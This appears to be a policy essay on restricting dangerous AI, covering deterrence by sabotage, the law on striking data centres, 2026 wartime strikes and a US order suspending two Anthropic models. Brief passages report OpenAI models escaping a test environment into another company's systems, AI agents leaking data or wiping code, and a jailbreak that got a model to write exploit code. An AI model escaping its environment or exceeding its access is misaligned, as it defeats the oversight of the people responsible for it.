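The two countries most likely to build superintelligence both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China could therefore risk nuclear war even by sabotaging American data centres with a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance, which is uncertain, to a war that could destroy their country, in which case China's threat to attack the data centres isn't credible.

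Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A reassuring precedent is the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but held back. China tested one in 1964.

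The milder forms of sabotage may also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become well protected against spies and hackers, missiles will be the only threat left, and a false report about one data centre could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit security to the level needed to keep out well-funded terrorists, so that the strongest states could still get in. That balance would be hard to maintain, because companies want to protect their models from all theft.

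Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that the danger comes from racing and that a clear escalation ladder reduces it. Clear warnings can prevent some accidents, but a leader who has publicly promised to act loses credibility by backing down, even when the evidence is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja don't show that the benefit outweighs this risk, and they would need to when nuclear powers are involved. They argue more convincingly that MAIM needn't meet every condition of nuclear deterrence. Its purpose is to disable a project, not to avenge an attack, so it can work even if nobody knows who was responsible.

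### What the law on force allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. A government following MAIM therefore couldn't excuse an unlawful threat to bomb a data centre by saying that it hoped never to carry it out.

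Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defence. Many accept a pre-emptive attack, which is meant to stop an assault that is about to happen. The traditional standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

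A preventive attack aims to stop a danger that may arise later, and most states and lawyers consider such attacks unlawful. In 2004 a panel set up by the UN Secretary-General advised any government with good arguments for preventive force to take them to the Security Council.

Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning peaceful options would fail, and proportionate, meaning it uses no more force than needed to end or prevent the attack. Proportionality in this sense is narrower than the four-question test, which includes all of a measure's benefits and drawbacks.

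Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the developer hopes it will invent weapons. The best legal argument for a strike is that a threat should count as "imminent" if this is the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states facing terrorists should consider whether they will get another chance to act. But he also listed the probability of an attack as a factor, and a project to build superintelligence doesn't show that its owner intends to attack.

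Hendrycks and Khoja write that the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make threatened sabotage proportionate self-defence. Current law doesn't support this view. By their reasoning, American work on the hydrogen bomb would have entitled the Soviet Union to bomb Los Alamos. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. Norms may change, but until they do, a state that acts on the new norm will look like an aggressor to everyone else.

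The legality of milder sabotage is less clear. International law has no general ban on espionage, but sabotage that interferes with another country's affairs is usually unlawful, and if it causes serious physical damage it may count as a use of force. The victim may lawfully respond with force only if the damage is grave enough to amount to an armed attack.

Yudkowsky's proposal could be made legal more easily than MAIM. A treaty can't remove the rights of a state that never joined it, but the Security Council can authorise force against any country that threatens the peace. If the United States, China and the other permanent members supported the ban, they could authorise a strike on a North Korean data centre. Each has a veto, so they could not authorise a strike on one another. An attack by the United States or China on the other would have to be justified as self-defence, where the legal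 case is weakest.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

Israel made the last-chance argument in 1981. Iraq was completing Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce plutonium for bombs. Once the reactor was running, an attack could have spread radiation over the city. On 7 June Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

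Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors had access to the reactor, which made it harder to argue that force was the only option. But the Council imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for breaking the law.

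Historians disagree about how much the raid achieved. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no determined programme to do so. The attack pushed Saddam Hussein to start a secret uranium enrichment programme. Enrichment was technically harder and the programme wasted a great deal of effort, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. Dan Reiter had similarly argued, in a 2005 article on preventive attacks against nuclear programmes, that the raid did little to delay Iraq and may have hastened its efforts.

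Captured Iraqi records also suggest that Israel's fear was reasonable. Hal Brands and David Palkki used them in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) to show that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons partly so that he could fight a conventional war against Israel. Without the raid, he might conceivably have had some plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990, though Braut-Hegghammer's account makes this less likely because the reactor was poorly suited to producing it. The raid probably closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

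Osirak was in some ways an easier target than a national AI industry. It was a single reactor that Iraq could not replace without foreign help, whereas a large AI developer can move its work to other data centres. An attack would also give a government good reason to hide and scatter its chips, which would slow the developer down but make later inspection harder and leave the attacker knowing less about what remained.

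Later events partly support Hendrycks and Khoja on changing norms. When Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, few governments protested and the Security Council did not condemn it. But governments had worried for decades about reactors that could make plutonium, and had treaties and inspectors to establish what was allowed, whereas data centres have no comparable history.

### When a state's attack could be proportionate

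Preventing human extinction or foreign domination is a legitimate aim. But if preventing domination justifies an attack, every state that fears domination has a right to attack. The United States leads in AI, so MAIM currently gives China a better excuse to attack American data centres than it gives the United States to attack Chinese ones. An American official who supports the doctrine should be willing to accept that.

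An attack would serve its aim only if the delay were useful. A ten-week delay could matter a great deal if the two governments were about to sign an agreement, or if researchers were close to finding out why a system had become dangerous. Otherwise, the attacker would probably face the same project again within a year, run by angrier and more secretive people.

The attacker would also have to show that milder measures had failed. Governments could first ask for an explanation, demand an inspection, cut off chip supplies or offer to slow their own work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND sets out a broader alternative based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

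An open attack by one nuclear power on another has the worst balance of benefits and harms. By the same count of lives as for the treaty, an attack that carried a 10 per cent chance of a war killing a billion people would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 1.25 percentage points to offset the expected deaths. If that probability were 10 per cent, a delay of a few months would have to cut it by an eighth. A delay could achieve this in an extreme emergency, but to justify attacking, a government would need far better evidence about a rival's AI than anyone now has, as well as a plan for using the time.

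Covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to kill people, so weaker evidence might justify it. It would still have to be narrow enough to spare ordinary users, and because it is secret, neither courts nor voters could check the reasons for it. Sabotage based on a false alarm could lead the victim to hide its work. A standing policy of sabotage is disproportionate, because the errors would accumulate while each success would cause only a short delay. A single act against a project that was clearly running out of control could be proportionate.

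The strongest case for bombing a data centre is a strike authorised by the Security Council on a known, isolated site, after a government had refused inspections and ignored sanctions. The strike would be lawful, and the government would have had a chance to avoid it. Besides delaying one project, it would protect an agreed limit that all the leading AI countries were obeying. The strike would be justified only if that limit were justified and likely to hold, and no such agreement exists. The airstrike Yudkowsky proposes could therefore become proportionate once there was an agreement of the kind he hopes for, but governments can't justify it as a way to bring that agreement about.

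### Attacks by private persons

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky wrote at length against violence by individuals. For people who think AI might kill everyone, the attack raised the question of why, if a state is justified in destroying a data centre to prevent that, a desperate citizen is not.

Yudkowsky argues mainly that violence by individuals would not work. If an executive or researcher were gone, somebody else would take over the work. If one company failed, others would buy the chips it would have used. Even if a whole country stopped, developers elsewhere could continue. Only a rule that applied everywhere could prevent superintelligence, and an individual can't create or enforce one. The violence therefore fails the second question of the proportionality test, because it doesn't serve its aim, however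 great the danger.

Violence is also likely to damage the cause. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read about violent or peaceful protests. Peaceful protest increased support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had an average effect slightly below zero, too small to distinguish from none. These experiments measured opinions, not changes in law, so they don't show whether violence ever succeeds politically. But a campaign for an AI treaty needs the trust of voters and governments, and attacks on people's homes make that trust harder to win.

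Private violence is objectionable partly because of how the decision is made, not only because of its results. A government that uses force has to answer to courts, voters or other states, at least in principle, and it can warn the target and call off the attack. A person acting alone decides in secret that the evidence is good enough and that somebody else should suffer if it's wrong. If this were acceptable, anyone who sincerely believed in a catastrophe could claim the same right, including people who thought that slowing AI would lead to millions of deaths.

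Some people respond that governments may fail to act because AI companies have so much political influence. That influence is a reason to organise, vote, sue and expose what the companies do. These efforts may fail, but they can lead to rules that bind every developer, which an attack on one person or building can't.

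## Wartime strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia

Iranian drones hit Amazon's commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and by October Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other's. These attacks provide the first real evidence of what bombing a data centre does to its owner and to everyone who relies on it. They are much weaker evidence about bombing as a way to prevent dangerous AI, because both wars had begun for other reasons and the attackers' stated aim was to hurt an enemy they were already fighting.

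### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel and several Gulf states. Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that on 1 March drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Soon afterwards, a drone strike nearby damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and, in places, water damage from firefighting.

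Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon later admitted that the damage across several zones was more than its services could withstand. NDTV names three large Emirati banks, the payments firm Hubpay and the ride-hailing company Careem among the businesses that reported serious disruption.

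The damage lasted much longer than most customers' outages. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, also reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

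SMEX, a digital-rights group, reported that further Iranian attacks damaged AWS sites in Bahrain later in March and in April. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) has also claimed strikes that nobody has confirmed. China Daily (2026) reported that the IRGC said in April it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and that Dubai's government called the claim false. In July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but Euronews (2026) had no response from Amazon or from American or Bahraini officials.

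Iran's explanations also changed. In March, its Fars news agency said the IRGC had struck the sites "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. heise online's *Iran* cautions that Iran might have invented this justification after hitting the sites by accident. The IRGC later described a Bahrain attack as revenge for assassinations (Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*) and the July attack as revenge for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026)). The British defence institute RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests Iran's broader aim was to restore deterrence by hurting America's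 Gulf allies and using up their air defences.

None of these aims was to slow AI development, though Iran may have wanted to disrupt the military use of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the American armed forces run some of their work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. There is no public evidence that they did so at the sites Iran hit. American rules normally keep military cloud data inside the United States or on its bases, although an army might still use a nearby data centre to run AI faster. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was not known whether the strikes had hindered any military.

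### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex and Sberbank

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres first. It struck those of eight companies, according to YAC News' *Drone strikes hit three Yandex data centres in four days* (2026). Russia called the strikes a "forced digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’*, 2026).

Ukrainian drones then hit three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs search, maps, taxis, payments and cloud computing. The first attack, on the night of 7 October, started a fire at Sasovo and closed the site. Drones disabled part of a site in Kaluga on 9 October and closed one in Vladimir on 11 October. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that no employees were hurt at Kaluga. There were no reports of injuries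 at Sasovo.

Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes how far the disruption spread. Some people could not access money held in Yandex Pay, and one said this left them unable to buy food. News sites, St Petersburg's airport and glucose-monitoring services for people with diabetes had problems. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had no part in the war, could not order taxis or food through Yandex.

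Yandex moved some work to undamaged sites and restored many services within days. On 11 October it said that search, maps, taxis and mail were returning, but some functions were still missing and it could not say when Yandex Pay would work fully (Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026)). The Sasovo and Vladimir sites were still shut the next day.

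President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was responding in kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* also calls the Yandex strikes retaliation. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places them in a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's biggest businesses depend on.

A Reuters report, published by CNA as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026), emphasised AI rather than retaliation. It covered a later strike in mid-October, probably the one on an unfinished data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The two descriptions could both be true, since a government can retaliate by hitting a target that matters for AI. But Zelensky's own words support retaliation, while a headline about AI ambitions is only weak evidence of what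 Ukraine intended. The headline of Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026), which reported further strikes on 23 October, is similarly weak evidence.

### Effects on AI development

The Yandex strikes probably set AI back more than the Gulf strikes did, but nobody has published a measurement. Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers at the sites that Ukraine hit. On 12 October it was still unclear what had happened to them. The chips could survive a building's loss of power, in which case Yandex could move them or restart them after repairs.

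According to Yandex's 2021 figures, the three machines had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips. At full rated speed, these could perform roughly 10^25 operations in 100 days, around the lower end of a frontier training run in 2025. Losing them would therefore be serious for Yandex, but it would hardly affect the rest of the world, because 3,800 chips are less than 0.03 per cent of the number that CSIS projected for the United States at the end of 2025, and most of the American chips are faster. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects minimal effect on the global AI race, citing a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the leaders.

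The A100s are old, but export restrictions on advanced chips would make them hard for Russia to replace. Amazon doesn't face that problem, and its recovery in the Gulf has been slow for other reasons, including the risk that the war will damage new equipment too.

In the Gulf, the clearest effect on AI has been on investment. The Emirates are reportedly reviewing Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles, which Iran had threatened by name. Insurance for such sites has become more expensive. But the strikes may change where AI companies build more than how much, because a company deterred from building in one country can build in another. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. It announced a $6 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana a few weeks before it gave up on the Emirati data.

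### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, and it binds both sides, whoever started the war. Its main rules on choosing targets are in a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I). Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, contains similar rules.

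Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. A building is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

1. It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A commercial data centre is not military by nature, so whether it counts as a military objective usually depends on its present use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs an army's AI systems contributes to military action, while one that only stores personnel records for park rangers does not. The particular building has to serve the army, so a company's contract with the army is not enough. A data centre that once trained a model the army now uses does not qualify on that basis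 alone if the army no longer needs the building.

The rule on future use matters for AI because a half-built data centre or an unfinished model has no present use. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, published in July, explains that an attacker needs reliable evidence that the enemy will put the object to military use, and that a mere possibility is not enough. Sberbank's unfinished site could therefore hardly become a lawful target just because the bank's AI might someday help the army.

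The advantage must also be military. Most states and legal scholars hold that political pressure and economic loss do not count. The United States would allow attacks on industries that sustain a war financially, such as oil exports. On the majority view, neither weakening the Russian economy nor a fall in Russian social-media bots would justify attacking Yandex. Zelensky attributed such a fall to the strikes, a claim that others soon disputed.

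Article 52 forbids Russia and Ukraine to attack civilian objects even in reprisal, so each needs evidence that the particular data centre it hits is a military objective. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications both governments have offered for treating data centres this way. Ukraine could have a good case if the Russian army was using the sites, but Zelensky's phrase about responding in kind does not establish that it was.

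Iran's first explanation is even weaker. An attacker has to find out what a data centre does for the enemy before bombing it, and in case of doubt must treat it as civilian. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) concludes that the Iranian attacks were probably war crimes. Just Security and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) are more cautious because the public record doesn't show how the enemy's forces used these sites. That caution seems right, since armies keep such arrangements secret. But if the sites had no military use and none was firmly planned, the strikes were unlawful.

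### A data centre shared by a bank, a hospital and an army

Suppose a bank, a hospital and an army rent servers in the same building during a war. The army uses its servers to analyse drone footage and choose targets. If disabling those servers would hinder the army's operations, the building is a military objective, and on the majority view this covers the whole building even if the army uses only a tenth of it. If the three tenants had separate buildings on one campus, the enemy could aim only at the army's.

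The attack could still be unlawful. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This comparison includes only some of the losses, and it depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so an attack is not lawful merely because it kills nobody.

| Expected loss | Does it count against the attack? |
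|---|---|
| Technicians killed in the building | Yes |
| Patients who die because the hospital's systems fail | Yes, if the attacker could foresee it |
| The bank's and hospital's servers | Disputed |
| Their data | Disputed |
| Customers who cannot pay by card for two days | No, unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger |

The United States and Israel would treat the civilian servers as part of the military objective because a bomb cannot hit the army's servers alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to the civilian servers as civilian harm. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an object, which matters when a strike could destroy a hospital's only copy of its patients' records.

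Suppose the commander expects the attack to kill two technicians and five patients. If the opposing army can switch to a second copy of its system elsewhere within an hour, the attack would achieve very little, and seven deaths would almost certainly be excessive. But if the system is the only one directing an offensive that is likely to kill hundreds of the commander's own soldiers that week, the attack might be lawful. The law has no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, so reasonable commanders could disagree about the many cases in between.

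Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. The commander must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off the attack if the harm turns out to be excessive. The commander must also look for a less harmful way to achieve the same result, such as a cyber operation that blocks only the army's access and so might spare the hospital. Civilians must be warned if circumstances permit. This is awkward with a data centre, because the army could move its software while the hospital copies its records.

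An army that shares a data centre with a hospital has duties too. Moffet and Travers argue that states should house military computing separately, much as they should keep munitions factories out of residential areas. Just Security calls for this only where feasible, and notes that Israel considers commercial clouds more capable than its own. Even if the army has neglected this duty, its enemy must still weigh the harm to patients.

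The four-question test would also count harms that Article 51 may leave out, such as a million people losing access to their savings for a week, so an attack can be lawful in war and still fail the test.

Unlike a data centre used by the army, one where an AI company trains a general-purpose model for civilian customers is a civilian object. The danger that the model might escape control does not change this, because it does not contribute to the enemy's military action. If the enemy's army had firm plans to use the finished model, the building might qualify as a military objective because of its intended use. But an advantage that depends on an unfinished model would be hard to call concrete and direct. Being at war therefore gives a state no general right to bomb its enemy's AI laboratories as a precaution.

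### Lessons for strikes meant to slow AI

The attacks support one assumption behind MAIM, the proposed standoff in which states threaten to wreck each other's AI projects. Large data centres are hard to defend, and an attacker can put one out of action for months. The attacks give less support to the idea that losing a data centre would stop a project. Most of Amazon's customers resumed work elsewhere, and Yandex restored many services while its damaged sites stayed shut. A developer with spare chips and a saved copy of its model could similarly resume a training run elsewhere. The United States, which has many large sites and can buy the best chips, would probably recover more like Amazon than like Yandex.

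Neither war showed whether a strike on a data centre in peacetime would start a war. Russia did not use its nuclear weapons after the attacks on Yandex, but this is weak reassurance because Ukraine had already been striking targets inside Russia for years, and adding another kind of target changed little. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be an open attack on a nuclear power with which the attacker was at peace.

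In both wars, attacks on data centres spread from one side to the other. American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, four days after Iran first hit Amazon. Russian strikes on Ukrainian sites led Ukraine to hit Russian ones. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting with the United States resumed. Countries at war attack many things, so this pattern doesn't prove that a peacetime strike would lead to more strikes. But a government planning a single limited attack should expect its own data centres to become targets.

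The strikes did not test deterrence either. There is no sign that Iran or Ukraine first demanded that the owners stop training a model or admit inspectors, so the owners had no chance to avoid an attack by complying. The Emirates' review of Stargate UAE shows that a threat can make a government reconsider a site. Giving up a site is much easier than abandoning AI, since investors can go elsewhere.

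Of these findings, the harm to civilians is the most likely to apply in peacetime. Two of the Yandex sites trained AI and also provided everyday cloud services, so even an attacker interested only in the supercomputers would have disrupted payments and medical apps. A strike on a site used only for training would harm fewer people, but a government would need to know what runs inside a building to choose such a site, and satellite images cannot show that.

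## Whether less restrictive measures would do

A government that bombs a data centre or cuts off its supply of chips stops a lot of harmless computing along with the work it considers dangerous. Such a restriction fails the proportionality test if a milder measure would achieve the aim nearly as well. Governments could build resilience, so that dangerous AI does less damage when it appears. They could also act against a particular model without restricting other computing.

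### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly as a "normal technology", took up the question of restrictions in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of what they say about jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that misuse is a real danger and that attackers, unlike hospitals, don't need years to adopt a new tool. But they want a stronger justification for an intervention the more of these marks it has:

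1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but nobody has yet demonstrated.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

They add that a precautionary measure is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative exists, which is close to the third question of the proportionality test. But the marks of an extraordinary measure don't reflect how much people lose. A trivial executive order could have all three marks, while a worldwide ban on large training runs would lack the third if legislatures approved it.

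Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention, because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. They think the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since the public is at most a few months behind the frontier. This is roughly right, though the lag in cybersecurity is nearer half a year. They go too far in saying that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. A criminal with a downloaded model faces no such bottleneck, but a country that wants to train its own frontier model needs a great many chips. Their argument is therefore much stronger against using chip controls to prevent misuse than against using them to preserve a national lead.

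They also expect restrictions to escalate. A government determined to prevent misuse through nonproliferation (keeping a dangerous capability out of others' hands) would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of this approach where they would stop. The worry is reasonable, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid even teaching some training methods.

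### Encryption and automatic bug-hunting

The essay's main historical warning is about encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Officials proposed requiring a government back door in every product, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

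The restrictions on encryption show how much harm a precautionary restriction can do, but they are a poor guide to the danger from AI. Encryption mainly protects its users, so restricting it made ordinary people less safe. A model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and which of them gains more can change over time.

Software testing is a closer comparison. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to other software until something breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers and similar tools have been better than any human at finding flaws for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Earlier changes went less smoothly. When the internet was young, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan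 concede that government help with security might have reduced the harm.

An AI model can do more than a fuzzer once a flaw has been found. A fuzzer typically reports a crash, and a skilled person has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on Firefox, so delays in delivering fixes can help attackers.

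### Repairing what AI finds

The 2026 figures are discouraging for resilience. VulnCheck counted only about 4 per cent of the AI-found flaws on Anthropic's public list as fixed. Some of the rest were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the list, so the true share is likely higher. But recorded flaws more than doubled in a year, and many maintainers of widely used software are volunteers.

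This evidence is a stronger argument against relying on existing defences than against investing in better ones. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect companies to solve the problem unaided. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. The US government has begun some of this work. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to fix first. It also directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The clearinghouse opened in July, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration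 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Building resilience is slow because it involves so many people. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect it partly because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Blaming those companies is also more satisfying than funding routine work such as software updates for hospitals.

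### Screening orders for DNA

Defenders have more opportunities to stop biological attacks. Even if a model explains how to make a pathogen, the attacker still has to buy materials, get access to special equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders by suppliers of synthetic DNA, and tracking access to dangerous materials. Experts could also try to produce dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. These measures would also work against an attacker who did not use AI.

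Screening DNA orders is a form of nonproliferation, because it keeps a dangerous input out of the wrong hands. It has the weakness Kapoor and Narayanan see in restrictions on AI, since an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. But it is far milder than a limit on compute. A laboratory ordering harmless DNA might wait a little longer, and nobody would lose access to AI. For biological misuse, a government should require good screening before calling a cap on training necessary. Screening would be less adequate if AI showed attackers how to avoid suppliers altogether.

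### Resilience when the AI itself is the problem

Resilience can also reduce the harm from AI accidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), lists cases in which AI agents have leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. Jackson applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If AI makes such accidents common, the countries that recover well may gain more from AI than those that develop it first.

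The same defences would make a more serious loss of control harder, because an AI system trying to steal money or take over computers would face the same security measures as a human attacker. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and got into another company's systems through flaws that somebody could have fixed. Offline backups and a reliable way to cut off an AI agent's access would also help.

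But a society can recover only if people are still in charge. Jackson has in mind accidents that cost millions to billions of dollars, well below a national catastrophe, and he treats human extinction as a separate extreme. A superintelligence could look for weaknesses the defenders had missed, and Scher and colleagues fear that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Resilience is therefore a good answer to clumsy or moderately capable systems, but it is no substitute for preventing anyone from building one that could overpower the defenders. How much this matters depends on how likely such a system is, which Christiano and Narayanan disagree about.

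### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government tried a control on particular models in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models off for everybody.

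Officials feared a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Spencer Fane reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the flaws Anthropic was shown were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic reproduced the results in tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated.

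Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts their number at more than 100. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised to let the government test future models before release and to share information about jailbreaks. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no precise criteria and did not promise Anthropic a hearing.

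On the public evidence, the order was disproportionate. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, but withdrawing two models achieves little if attackers can get the same help from other models. As with Bank Mellat, the government singled out one source of a risk that comparable sources also posed. A milder measure was also available, since Anthropic could have improved its filter while the models stayed online. Officials may have had better evidence than they disclosed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

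The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet covered every foreign national. The letter also treated use of a model as an export, although users receive only the model's answers, not its files. For years, BIS had held that using rented chips was not an export. The department could argue that distillation lets users copy much of a model, but the essay calls this argument weak because BIS's rules don't count potential access to a technology as releasing it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds.

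### A voluntary framework that critics call licensing

The executive order of 2 June had set out a less restrictive approach. It followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, which had exposed tens of thousands of software flaws, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

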